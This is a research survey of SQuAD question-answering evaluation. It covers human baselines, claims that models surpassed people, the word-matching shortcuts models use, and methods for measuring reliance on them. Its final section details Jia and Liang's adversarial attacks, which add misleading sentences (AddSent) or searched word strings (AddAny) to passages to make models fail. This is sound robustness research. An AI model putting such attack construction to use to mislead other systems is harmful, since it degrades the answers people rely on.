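For SQuAD 1.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues took the second of the three or more answers to each question as the human prediction and scored it against the others. People scored 86.8 F1 on the test set and 90.5 on the development set. Some papers, including the one by Trischler and colleagues, give the development set figure as SQuAD's human score.

The human score of 91.2 for version 1.1 was still based on one worker's answer, scored against the remaining answers, and not on a majority vote (Rajpurkar, 2017, *The Stanford Question Answering Dataset*). The score most likely rose because the cleaning corrected some answers and removed others. The old human score on the test set had also been oddly low. People scored 3.7 points lower there than on the development set, although the logistic regression model scored 51.0 F1 on both, which suggests that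 the two sets were about equally hard. With version 1.1, the human score on the test set moved close to the earlier development score.

Scoring one worker's answer against the others' also puts people at a disadvantage, because the worker has one fewer reference to match than a model does. If three workers mark three slightly different spans, the human EM for that question is 0 whichever worker is scored, while a model that reproduces any of the three spans gets full marks.

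SQuAD's human score also depends on whose answer happens to be second. *FQuAD* (2020), which introduced a French counterpart to SQuAD, reduces this dependence by using each of three answers in turn as the prediction and averaging the results. Human F1 was 92.1 on its first test set and 90.5 on 3,405 questions added later, while EM fell from 78.4 to 74.1. Because the method stayed the same, *FQuAD* reasonably concludes that the new questions were harder. The changes in SQuAD's human score don't support such a conclusion.

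For version 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues hired new workers and suggested they spend a minute per question, up from 24 seconds for the earlier answers. They told the workers to expect both answerable and unanswerable questions in every paragraph. They collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and used the majority answer, breaking ties in favour of answering over abstaining and shorter answers over longer ones. Voting removes many individual mistakes, and they note that the single-worker method had probably underestimated human accuracy on version 1.1. Even so, the majority answers scored only 89.5 F1, probably because of both harder questions and the labelling errors.

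Other people have scored very differently on version 1.1. The four English speakers tested by Trischler and colleagues scored 80.7 F1, while the trained annotators in Miller and colleagues' study scored 95.1.

Practice with the answer format may explain much of the difference between these scores. Miller and colleagues point out that the original crowdworkers did not know how much detail a typical SQuAD answer includes and received no feedback, whereas models are trained on 87,599 examples of the preferred style. On the development set of SQuAD's first version, Rajpurkar and colleagues found that human F1 was 95.4 for people's names, which have obvious boundaries, but 82.4 for verb phrases, which often don't.

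### Claims that models had passed people

The official SQuAD leaderboard gives dated scores on the hidden test sets, so readers can check when models passed each human score. Many entries are ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models.

| Date | Entry | Version | EM relative to human | F1 relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2018 | r-net+ (ensemble), Microsoft | 1.1 | +0.3 | −2.7 |
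| 5 January 2018 | SLQA+ (ensemble), Alibaba | 1.1 | +0.1 | −2.6 |
| 26 September 2018 | nlnet (ensemble), Microsoft | 1.1 | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 5 October 2018 | BERT (single model), Google | 1.1 | +2.8 | +0.6 |
| 20 March 2019 | BERT + DAE + AoA (ensemble), HIT and iFLYTEK | 2.0 | +0.3 | +0.02 |
| 4 June 2021 | IE-Net (ensemble), Ricoh | 2.0 | +4.1 | +3.8 |
| 24 July 2021 | ANNA (single model), LG | 1.1 | +8.3 | +4.5 |

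The two systems from January 2018 passed the human score on EM but were still well behind on F1. A model would show this pattern if it had learned where SQuAD answers usually begin and end but picked the wrong part of the passage more often than humans did. Alibaba's lead on EM was 13 questions out of 9,533, and the human score came from a single worker's answers. In 2018, Rajpurkar and colleagues claimed only that some systems had surpassed human exact match.

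According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), models first passed the human baseline on F1 in September 2018 for SQuAD 1.1 and in March 2019 for SQuAD 2.0. The leaderboard supports both dates, but the report is wrong to say that the human baseline came from multiple-choice questions.

The date when models caught up with humans on SQuAD depends on which human score is used. An ensemble from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had already passed version 1.0's human score of 86.8 F1 in November 2017, with 87.4. BERT's best ensemble was still almost two points below the trained annotators' score of 95.1 in October 2018, and XLNet was the first model to match that score, in May 2019.

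On version 2.0, the leading ensemble first passed the human score by only 0.02 F1, or about two questions out of 8,862. Later entries widened the gap, and by 2021 the best models were clearly above the workers' majority vote. These models reproduced the reference answers more closely than untrained workers could, even when several workers voted, so their lead was not an accident of measurement.

In 2025, Wu and colleagues still described BERT-style models' performance on SQuAD as superhuman. That is fair for the in-distribution test sets if "human" means the crowdworkers of 2016 and 2018. The comparison doesn't cover changed passages, because neither the people nor the models were tested on any.

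### Similar names and a different score for chat models

"Adversarial SQuAD" usually refers to the test sets by Jia and Liang, which add a misleading sentence to passages from version 1.1 and keep the original questions and answers. Scores on these sets differ by procedure, since AddSent takes a model's worst result over up to five altered passages, while AddOneSent uses one of them at random. "AdversarialQA" is a separate collection from 2020, with new questions that people wrote to defeat a particular model. Its three parts are named after the models BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. The creators of SQuAD 2.0 also call its unanswerable questions adversarial. The conference version of their paper called the dataset SQuADRUn.

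Models that write their own answers create a different problem, because a correct answer can score low. Asked which team represented the AFC, a chat model may respond, "The Denver Broncos represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50." EM is 0 because the sentence is not identical to the reference answer, "Denver Broncos". After the script removes the articles, two of the eight remaining words are in the reference, so precision is 1/4, recall is 1 and F1 is only 40.

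For this reason Wu and colleagues scored chat models by inclusion match, which counts a response as correct if it contains any of the reference answers. They kept F1 for BERT-style models and for Flan-T5, a model trained to give short answers on such tasks. To detect abstentions by chat models, they searched for phrases such as "unanswerable" from a list they had compiled by reading the models' output.

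Inclusion match gives full marks to the sentence about the Broncos, but it would also give them to "It was either the Carolina Panthers or the Denver Broncos" and to a response that copied out the whole passage. In other cases it is stricter than F1. The response "the Broncos" gets 0 because it doesn't contain the full reference, although its F1 is 67. Abstentions are also hard to score. "I cannot answer the question, but it may be the Bald Eagle Protection Act" would count as abstaining, even though it offers the distractor as a guess.

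An inclusion match of 90 for a chat model is not equivalent to an F1 of 90 for a span-prediction model, so these scores cannot be used to rank the two models. Wu and colleagues avoid much of this problem by measuring the relative change in each model's score when the passage changes. They use the development sets because not all test sets are public, and they keep only questions whose passages have a suitable revision in Wikipedia's history. Even their absolute F1 scores are therefore not directly comparable with those on the leaderboard.

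## Why matching words and answer types is often enough

A model can answer many SQuAD questions by finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question and returning the phrase of the expected type nearest to those words. A careful reader would often give the same answer, so a correct prediction doesn't show whether the model understood the passage.

### One question worked by hand

*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) discusses a SQuAD question about the James Bond film *Spectre*: "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" The first sentence of the passage reports that hackers targeted Sony Pictures Entertainment in November 2014 and released details of executives' e-mails. The next sentence mentions memos about the film's production, and the last mentions a statement by Eon Productions.

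The rule counts the words each sentence shares with the question, ignoring very common ones such as "did" and "the". The first sentence shares "hackers", "Sony", "Pictures" and "e-mail", more than either of the others. The answer to a "when" question should be a time, and the only time in the passage is "November 2014", which is correct.

To answer by understanding the passage, a reader has to infer from the release of the e-mails that someone got into an e-mail system, because the passage doesn't state this. The rule produces the same answer without that inference.

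Suppose someone added an invented sentence: "In June 2015, Sony Pictures bought a new e-mail system to keep hackers out." It shares five words with the question, because it also contains "system". The rule now returns "June 2015", while the reader still answers "November 2014".

Training on the original passage doesn't favor the inference over the rule, because the loss doesn't depend on how the model arrives at the marked answer. Only questions on which the rule fails can train the model to do anything better, so if the rule worked for 80% of the training questions, only the other 20% could do this. A test set from the same source has about the same mix, so a model that follows the rule also scores well there. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut because it lets a model answer most of a dataset correctly without doing the intended task.

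### Simple systems that match words and types

When Rajpurkar and colleagues introduced SQuAD in 2016, they tested a simple sliding-window baseline. It scores each candidate phrase by the words and word pairs that the rest of its sentence shares with the question, then compares the top candidates by how well the nearby words match. It reached 20.0 F1 on the test set, compared with 4.3 for random guessing. The baseline ignores answer types, so it has little basis for choosing a date over a name in the same sentence.

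The logistic regression model used many more features and scored 51.0 F1. It also learned which kinds of phrase go with which question words, and which individual words tend to go together. For "What causes precipitation to fall?", the passage reads "falls under gravity", and one feature pairs "cause" in the question with "under" beside the candidate answer. A model can learn this pairing without understanding causes, but not by counting shared words. When Rajpurkar and colleagues removed the word-pairing features and those that trace grammatical links, leaving mostly shared words, phrase types and lengths, F1 on the development set fell from 51.0 to 35.8.

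The full logistic regression model chose the right sentence 79.3% of the time, about as often as Trischler and colleagues' word-overlap formula. Most of the model's difficulty therefore lay in finding the right words within the sentence.

Neural models were better at choosing the sentence. Wadhwa, Chandu and Nyberg (2018), in *Comparative Analysis of Neural QA models on SQuAD*, tested four of them, including BiDAF. The models chose the right sentence for 91% to 94% of the questions, so they must have learned something that word counts miss, but they marked the exact span for only 66% to 72%. One question was about a luxury division of Toyota. The passage lists Honda, Toyota and Nissan with their luxury divisions, "Acura, Lexus and Infiniti, respectively", and the predicted answer was all three divisions. To answer correctly, a model has to use "respectively" to match each division to its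 company.

Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, designed neural models around the matching rule. Their example is "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage first mentions building activity in palaces and churches, then names two palaces and the church, each followed by its dates. All three dates have the right type, and "1688-1692" is correct because it follows the name of the church. Counting the words each sentence shares with the question would favour the earlier sentence, which has "building", "activity", "occurred" and "churches". Weissenborn and colleagues' version of the rule avoids this problem by looking for important question words near each candidate answer, without choosing a sentence first.

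Their simplest model scores every span of up to ten words. One part of the score compares the span and its neighbouring words with the answer type the question asks for, such as "who" or "what year". The other part measures how many question words, or similar words, occur within 5, 10 and 20 words on each side of the span. Although this model barely uses word order, it reached 56.2 F1 on the development set, more than the logistic regression model.

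Their stronger model, FastQA, processes the passage with a recurrent network. A basic version of this network scored 58.2 F1 on the development set. Adding a yes-or-no input for whether each passage word occurs in the question raised the score to 71.8. The complete FastQA scored 77.1 on the test set, close to BiDAF's 77.3, even though FastQA has no layer that compares every passage word with every question word.

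Weissenborn and colleagues checked by hand whether FastQA's answers fitted the rule. It accounted for 44 of 50 correct answers and 35 of 55 errors. The errors are better evidence for the rule, because a careful reader would also have given the correct answers. One question asks for the date of the record low temperature in Fresno. The passage gives July 8, 1905, for the record high and January 6, 1913, for the record low. Both dates fit "On what date", and FastQA chose the wrong one. Still, the researchers were judging their own rule, and 20 of the errors had other causes. FastQA also scored about 20 points higher than the model that came closest to using the rule alone.

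### Hiding part of the question or the passage

Researchers can also look for shortcuts by withholding information that a reader would need. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested models on five datasets, giving them only the question or only the passage. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a collection of artificial stories, passage-only models got more than half of the answers right. The Children's Book Test provides 20 sentences of a story with each question, but models were comparably accurate when given only the last one. Kaushik and Lipton considered SQuAD and a dataset based on CNN articles better constructed.

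That is a point in SQuAD's favour, but models could still be following the matching rule. A model that follows it searches the passage for words from the question, so it will also fail if the question or the passage is missing.

Sugawara and colleagues gave BiDAF only the first one, two or four words of each question. In a separate test, they found the sentence in the passage that shared the most words with the question, ignoring common words and word endings, and checked whether it contained the answer. It did for 76.3% of the SQuAD questions and 46.3% of the NewsQA questions.

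| Test | SQuAD F1 | NewsQA F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full questions and passages | 77.2 | 56.4 |
| First four words of the question | 44.6 | 44.4 |
| First two words | 25.0 | 30.3 |
| First word | 14.9 | 23.8 |
| Answer in the most similar sentence | 80.6 | 59.7 |
| Same questions, all other sentences removed | 82.8 | 70.9 |
| Answer in a different sentence | 66.4 | 53.5 |

Given only the word "When" from a question about Sony, BiDAF still returned "November 2014". It reached an F1 of at least 50 on 22.4% of SQuAD questions from their first two words alone, but needed more of the question for most of the others.

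On about three quarters of SQuAD questions, BiDAF scored slightly higher when given only the sentence most similar to the question than when given the whole passage. But it also scored 66.4 F1 on questions whose answer was not in that sentence, where a model that always took its answer from that sentence would have scored close to zero.

Sugawara and colleagues also used the two tests to separate easy questions from hard ones. The hard subset makes up 15.7% of SQuAD's development set, and BiDAF scored 45.2 F1 on it. In samples they labelled by hand, hard questions more often required background knowledge or several sentences. The score of 45.2 somewhat exaggerates the effect of the shortcuts, because they selected the hard questions partly by BiDAF's own failures on shortened questions. The score is also difficult to reconcile with the table. If all the hard questions have their answer outside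 the most similar sentence, BiDAF would need an impossible F1 of about 108 on the other questions with answers outside that sentence to reach the table's average of 66.4.

*Towards Inference-Oriented Reading Comprehension* tested models on questions where matching words is less helpful for finding the answer. Annotators wrote questions that required combining a passage from a news article with one from Wikipedia. The sentence most similar to the question contained the answer only 27% to 31% of the time. Three models trained on SQuAD scored 77 to 80 F1 on SQuAD but only 43 to 50 on these questions. Their most common error was to answer from a wrong sentence that shared many words with the question. The test had only 51 questions, and its passages were longer than SQuAD's and included news articles, so the reduced overlap probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

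Other datasets have some of the same clues. Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards*, took 50 examples from each of six datasets and marked the sentences needed for the answer. They left out SQuAD because models had already passed its human score. They then trained a logistic regression model to find the marked sentences using five features:

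- the number of words a sentence shares with the question
- the length of the longest word sequence they share
- whether the sentence is the only one with a particular question word
- whether it is the only one with a particular two-word sequence from the question
- the sentence's place in the passage

The model's F1 for finding the sentences was 66 on DROP (which often requires arithmetic), 26 on NewsQA and 11 on MS MARCO (which uses search queries). So these clues are useful, but usually not sufficient. In one example from the HotpotQA dataset, the question asks for "the 2010 population" of a city described by its distance to an Air Force station. The question seems to need two passages, but only one sentence in all the passages contains "2010", and it gives the population.

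Schlegel and colleagues also looked for small words that change the meaning of a sentence. They give an invented example: "Brady scored a 42 yard TD. Brady almost scored a 50 yard TD." A model that ignores "almost" will give the wrong length for the longest touchdown (TD). The only such words they found that mattered for an answer were negations, in 2% to 4% of the examples from three datasets. A model that ignored such words would therefore score only slightly lower on these datasets.

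### Definitions of the main shortcuts

Later researchers divided the matching rule into parts and added features that have nothing to do with wording. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, measured seven shortcuts, including these six:

| Shortcut | What the model relies on | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | High lexical overlap | Number of words that occur in both question and passage |
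| Distance to question words | The answer is close to a word from the question | Number of words between the answer and the nearest question word |
| Keyword match | The answer has distinctive words in common with the question | Similarity of question and answer, with rarer words counting more |
| Entity type | The answer is a name of the type requested, such as a person after "who" | Number of names of that type in the passage |
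| Answer length | The answer is only a few words long | Number of words in the answer |
| Answer position | The answer comes early in the passage | Number of the sentence that contains the answer |

The seventh is whether the answer comes before or after the subject of the question in the passage.

Papers define these shortcuts differently, so results for shortcuts with the same name may not be comparable. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) uses the same measuring software as Mikula and colleagues but describes "shared words" as the assumption that the answer itself contains words from the question. Other papers count entity type as a usable shortcut only if the passage has a single name of the right type.

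### Which shortcuts models learn first

Answer position is the crudest of these shortcuts, because a model can use it without looking at the question. Ko and colleagues (2020) found that models trained only on examples with the answer in the first sentence learned to take their answers from there. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) studied what happens when several shortcuts all work.

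They selected training examples from SQuAD 1.1 and Natural Questions that three shortcuts could solve:

- *Position:* the answer is in the first sentence.
- *Word matching:* the answer is in the sentence that has the longest word sequence in common with the question.
- *Type matching:* the answer is a name, date or similar expression, and the passage has no other of its type.

They then tested the models on examples where only one of the three shortcuts worked. A model that had learned to rely on position, for instance, should do well when the answer is in the first sentence, even if the other two fail.

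BERT and RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but different pretraining, both did best on examples that could be solved only by using position. This held for both datasets throughout training, and the score on these examples rose sharply within the first several hundred steps. Both models also scored higher when only word matching or only type matching worked than when no shortcut did, so they had learned a mixture of the three shortcuts. RoBERTa did better than BERT on examples that no shortcut could solve.

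Shinoda and colleagues also measured how easy each shortcut is to learn. They trained a model on a small portion of examples that only one shortcut could solve, recorded how poorly it predicted the answers in the next portion, added that portion to the training data and started again. The total is

$$L = -\sum_{i}\sum_{n \in \text{portion } i+1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_n \mid x_n)$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the model's weights after training on the first $i$ portions, $x_n$ is a question with its passage and $y_n$ is the answer. A low total means that the model needed few examples to predict the rest well. The results, in thousands of bits, were:

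| Only working shortcut | BERT, SQuAD | RoBERTa, SQuAD | BERT, Natural Questions | RoBERTa, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 4.65 | 4.22 | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 | 11.76 | 8.83 |

Position was the easiest shortcut to learn in three of the four cases, and by a wide margin on Natural Questions. For RoBERTa on SQuAD, word matching was easier, although it had relied more on position when all three shortcuts were available.

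These experiments show what models learn when every training example permits a shortcut. In ordinary SQuAD training, many answers come after the first sentence of the passage, so a model that always chose that sentence would often be wrong. Shinoda and colleagues found that the easier a shortcut is to learn, the smaller the share of counterexamples a model needs in training to do equally well on questions where the shortcut works and questions where it fails. Štefánik and colleagues tested models trained on all of SQuAD and kept only the five shortcuts that mattered for most of them, which did not include answer position.

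### Measuring how much a model relies on a shortcut

Researchers can measure reliance by splitting a test set according to whether a shortcut works and comparing the model's accuracy on the two parts. Mikula and colleagues developed a version of this method that allows for chance. For the distance shortcut, they choose a threshold and divide SQuAD's development questions into those whose answer is closer to a question word and those whose answer is farther away. They draw 800 questions at random from each group, compute EM, and repeat this 100 times. They then discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the scores in each group. If the remaining scores run from $l_1$ to $u_1$ in one group and from $l_2$ to $u_2$ in the other, the measured reliance is

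$$\max(0,\; l_1 - u_2,\; l_2 - u_1)$$

Suppose a model scores between 84 and 89 when the answer is near a question word and between 74 and 80 when it is not. The measured reliance is the gap between the two ranges, $84 - 80 = 4$ points, although their midpoints are 9.5 points apart. If the ranges overlap, the measured reliance is 0. The researchers search for the threshold for "near" that gives the largest difference, but they treat the result as a minimum because a better threshold may exist.

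Scores may also differ between the groups because one group is harder. To check this, Mikula and colleagues scored SQuAD's human annotators against each other in the same way. The annotators' scores differed considerably only for answer length, probably because people disagree more about where a longer answer starts and ends. Most models were affected by length about as much as people were, so a model's lower score on long answers is weak evidence of a shortcut.

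A model can also appear less reliant on a shortcut just by getting worse at the easier questions. Mikula and colleagues therefore report the score on the harder questions as well.

In 2025, Štefánik and colleagues applied the method to ten SQuAD-trained models, five of which were among the thirty most downloaded question-answering models on Hugging Face. They express the difference between the groups as a percentage of the model's accuracy. The three models below share a training setup but differ in size or pretraining.

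| | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM on SQuAD | 81.0 | 84.8 | 87.9 |
| Drop by distance to question words | 11.6% | 7.7% | 5.1% |
| Drop by entity type | 3.7% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Drop by keyword match | 2.2% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Drop by shared words | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Drop by answer length | 16.8% | 12.5% | 12.1% |
| Average drop | 7.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |

Apart from answer length, distance to question words mattered most for all ten models. The matching rule uses this distance when it picks the phrase nearest to the shared words. The total number of shared words made little difference.

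Even BERT-base's drop of 11.6% is far smaller than you would expect if the model only picked the nearest suitable phrase. It still answered most questions correctly when the answer was farther from the question's words. But these are ordinary SQuAD passages, which may not contain a plausible wrong answer even when the shortcut doesn't lead to the right one. The added sentence about June 2015 is a harder test because it contains a specific wrong answer that the shortcut would select. Jia and Liang's AddSent test uses sentences of this kind.

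### Varied sentences, larger models and longer training

Rajpurkar and colleagues presented evidence in 2016 that SQuAD requires more than matching. They found that the question and the answer sentence differed in structure in 64.1% of the examples they labelled. Their logistic regression model did worse as this difference grew, while people did equally well throughout.

Yet varied structure does little to hinder a rule that ignores structure. In their example about the Shakespeare scholar on the faculty, the answer, David Bevington, comes directly after the words "Shakespeare scholar", so the matching rule finds it easily. The 64.1% figure shows that the questions are not copies of the text, but it doesn't measure how many of them the rule would get wrong.

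Results from larger models are stronger counter-evidence. In the comparison by Mikula and colleagues, moving from RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large lowered the measured reliance on shortcuts by 1.2 points on average, the largest reduction from any change of pretrained model. Flan-T5, which was trained on more than 1,800 tasks including SQuAD, came close to the human level. But training on many tasks was not enough by itself. Shortcuts affected the accuracy of T0, a multi-task model that was not trained on SQuAD, even more than that of models trained on SQuAD alone.

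Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) tested overlap more directly in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*. Trained annotators rewrote 365 questions from SQuAD 2.0 so that more than 85% of the content words, excluding names, also occurred in the relevant text. About half were unanswerable. One is "Who made Edward the Confessor into an Earl?", but in the passage Edward made someone else an earl. A model that treats high overlap as a sign of an answer will do well on the answerable questions and badly on the unanswerable ones. The table shows the gap between the two, in percentage points, for span-prediction models after one and six passes through the training data.

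| Model | Gap after one pass | Gap after six passes |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-base | 36.6 | 31.2 |
| ELECTRA-large | 20.4 | 11.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 18.9 | 20.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 11.2 | 13.8 |

ELECTRA is another BERT-like model. In both families, the larger model had a much smaller gap. A gap doesn't necessarily come from word overlap, because a model that answers too often, however the question is worded, would also have one. All four models were tested on the same questions, so comparing sizes is still informative, but part of the improvement may come from abstaining at the right times.

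Longer training reduced the gap for ELECTRA but slightly increased it for RoBERTa. The evidence for longer training is much stronger in natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Five more passes over the training data cut BERT-base's gap on that task from 93.7 to 18.5 points, while its accuracy on the standard development set rose only from 83.8% to 84.5%. The way a model reaches its answers can therefore change greatly while its standard score barely changes.

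Bandel and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from rare examples. They measured the perplexity of pretrained models on new Wikipedia sentences; lower perplexity means better word prediction. On common kinds of sentence, RoBERTa-large did only slightly better than RoBERTa-base, scoring 2.2 against 2.4. On unusual sentences the gap was wider, at 9.4 against 14.1. If the same ability carries over to training on questions, a larger model could learn more from the minority of SQuAD examples on which word matching gives the wrong answer.

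## Adding a misleading sentence to the passage

In 2017, Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models on SQuAD passages with an added sentence containing a plausible wrong answer. The models' average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human F1 fell by 3.4 points when each passage had one added sentence, picked at random.

### What counts as a valid attack

Adversarial accuracy is a model's average F1 on altered examples. For a model $f$, an adversary $A$ and a test set $D$ of passages $p$, questions $q$ and answers $a$, it is

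$$\text{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D} v\big(A(p,q,a,f),\, f\big)$$

where $v$ is the F1 of the model's answer to the altered example. The adversary's inputs include $f$ because some attacks consult the model before choosing an alteration. This number means little unless the stated answer remains correct and the example stays close to the original. Otherwise an adversary could bring any model to zero by deleting the answer from the passage, or simply substitute a harder question about another text.

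All of Jia and Liang's attacks keep the question and the answer and add a sentence $s$ to the end of the passage, which gives $(p+s,\, q,\, a)$. The new example is valid as long as $s$ doesn't contradict the correct answer. Jia and Liang call the decision to add $s$ at the end somewhat arbitrary. A sentence at the beginning would displace the topic sentence, and one in the middle could separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to.

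Attacks on image classifiers exploit the opposite weakness, which Jia and Liang call oversensitivity. An attacker changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier changes its label. The equivalent for text would be to paraphrase the passage, but this is hard to do reliably and automatically because most edits to a sentence change its meaning.

Jia and Liang used edits that change the meaning of a sentence. One SQuAD question asks which city Nikola Tesla moved to in 1880, and the answer is Prague. The sentence "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" is about another person and another year, so it can't answer the question. A model that answers "Chicago" once this sentence is added to the passage is overstable, meaning that it responds to a sentence the same way even after a change in wording has changed the sentence's meaning.

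### How AddSent writes the sentence

AddSent, the main attack, has four steps. Jia and Liang illustrate them with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and replaces names and numbers with the nearest word in a set of pretrained word vectors. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
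2. The program invents an answer. It assigns the correct answer to one of 26 types and looks up the fake answer that Jia and Liang chose for that type. Here the correct answer is a proper noun that the software did not recognise as a person, place or organisation, and the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written grammar rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
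4. Five crowdworkers independently correct the statement. Three others then remove any version that is ungrammatical or incompatible with the correct answer.

Up to five versions of the sentence pass the workers' checks. AddSent tries each one on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer, so it requires access to the model's answers but not its internal workings. AddOneSent picks one of these versions at random without running the model, so every model gets the same passages. If the program finds no word to change, or the workers reject every version, the passage stays unchanged and still counts towards the average.

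The finished sentence about NBC repeats "division", "handles", "television" and "distribution" from the question, and it contains a name, which is the kind of answer the question asks for. The matching rule described in the previous section would favor it for both reasons.

### AddAny and AddCommon

AddAny gives up on grammar and searches for any ten words that make a particular model fail. It starts with ten random words from the 1,000 most frequent in a standard collection of American English. It then visits the ten positions in random order. At each one it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps whichever lowers the model's expected F1 the most:

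$$\mathbb{E}[F_1] = \sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a)\, F_1(\hat a, a)$$

Here $P(\hat a)$ is the probability the model gives to the answer $\hat a$. The search uses this average because changing one word usually leaves the F1 of the model's top answer the same, so that score rarely shows which replacement helped. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and a completely wrong answer 0.2. A replacement that shifts these to 0.6 and 0.4 leaves the top answer correct but lowers the expected F1 from 80 to 60.

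The search stops as soon as the model's top answer has an F1 of 0. If it hasn't succeeded after three passes over the ten positions, it adds four new random starting points and continues for up to three more passes. With a ten-word question, one pass takes about 300 queries to the model, and an example on which the search keeps failing can take thousands. Because of this, Jia and Liang ran all their tests on 1,000 randomly chosen questions from the development set.

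AddCommon works the same way but draws only on the common words, without adding the words of the question. Crowdworkers did not check the output of either search. Jia and Liang read 100 of the AddAny examples that had fooled the BiDAF ensemble and found that the added text was gibberish and never contradicted the correct answer.

### How far the scores fell

Jia and Liang developed the attacks using single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and of Match-LSTM, Wang and Jiang's model. The table gives F1 scores.

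| | Match-LSTM | Match-LSTM ensemble | BiDAF | BiDAF ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
| AddOneSent | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| AddSent | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 |
| AddCommon | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 |
| AddAny | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

The four models averaged 31.3 under AddSent and 6.7 under AddAny. To check that the weaknesses were not specific to two designs, Jia and Liang ran AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve more models that they had not used during development. All sixteen models together averaged 36.4 under AddSent and 46.6 under AddOneSent.

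A model's score on the original passages was a poor guide to its score under attack. The BiDAF ensemble beat the single BiDAF model by 4.5 points on the original passages but did no better under AddSent. The ReasoNet ensemble, the best model on the original passages, fell from 81.1 to 39.4. Dynamic Chunk Reader fell from 69.3 to 37.8, which narrowed the gap between the two from 11.8 points to 1.6.

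The two versions of a model called Mnemonic Reader scored highest, at 46.2 and 46.6. Jia and Liang suggest that this is because one of its layers compares distant parts of the passage with each other, which may help it collect all the evidence for the correct answer. They did not test this by removing the layer.

### How people did on the same passages

Three crowdworkers answered each question by copying from the passage, and Jia and Liang took the majority answer, or a random one if all three differed. People scored 92.6 F1 on the original passages, 79.5 under AddSent and 89.2 under AddOneSent. Jia and Liang did not test people on AddAny, because its search would have required human answers to thousands of versions of each question.

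Much of the 13.1-point drop in the human score under AddSent comes from the scoring method. AddSent counts the worst answer over several versions of a passage, and people make occasional mistakes on any passage. Suppose a group of three workers has a 7.4% chance of answering wrongly each time, which would fit the score of 92.6. If a question has three versions and the mistakes are independent, the chance of three correct answers is $0.926^3$, or 79.4%, even if the added sentences mislead nobody. With five versions, the chance of all correct answers is 68.1%. Real mistakes cluster on the harder questions, so chance probably accounts for less of the drop than calculated here.

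Among the questions that people answered correctly on the original passage but wrongly after the misleading sentence was added, only 27.3% of the wrong answers came from that sentence, which also suggests that many of the errors were ordinary mistakes.

Unlike a person, a span-prediction model always gives the same answer when it receives the same passage, so its answers differ between versions only because the added sentences differ. AddOneSent is still the fairer test for comparing models with people, because it doesn't select the worst of several attempts. On that test, the sixteen models lost an average of 28.8 points, more than eight times as much as people did.

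### What the models' errors have in common

Jia and Liang looked at questions that the four main models answered exactly right on the original passage but wrong under AddSent. In 96.6% of these cases, the wrong answer came from the added sentence, as we would expect if the models relied on matching words and answer types.

In 5.0% of the single BiDAF model's failures, the predicted answer had more than 29 words, which is longer than any answer in the development set. This can happen when the predicted end moves into the added sentence while the start stays in the original text. Match-LSTM has a fixed rule that prevents very long answers.

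Jia and Liang also compared the questions a model still answered correctly under attack with those it got wrong. For the BiDAF ensemble, 41.5% of the questions it got right shared a four-word sequence with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. This fits the matching rule, since the altered sentence is less likely to mislead the model when a long phrase from the question appears word for word in the original passage.

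The BiDAF ensemble was also more likely to answer correctly despite the added sentence when the question was short. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of its successes and 11.8% of its failures. AddSent changes at least one word of every question before turning it into the added sentence. After one change, the added sentence still shares many words with a long question and can mislead the model, but it can become irrelevant to a short one.

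Counting identical words doesn't explain the model's error in one of Jia and Liang's examples. The question asks for the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The passage says that John Elway won that game at age 38, in a sentence that shares "38", "Super", "Bowl" and "XXXIII" with the question. The added sentence, "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", shares only "quarterback" and "Bowl" with the question, yet the BiDAF ensemble changed its answer from Elway to Dean.

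A likely explanation is that BiDAF compares words by their vectors, so "37" can count as a near match for "38" and "XXXIV" for "XXXIII". AddSent chooses replacement names and numbers by the same kind of similarity, which makes them especially hard for such a model to tell apart from the originals. Jia and Liang read 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures. The added sentence had a different name in 75, an antonym in 33 and a different number or date in 17, with more than one change in some sentences.

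Matching can't explain the results for AddCommon, however. Its search doesn't take words from the question, but the average F1 of the four models still fell to 46.1. The models must have had other weaknesses, which a long enough search could find.

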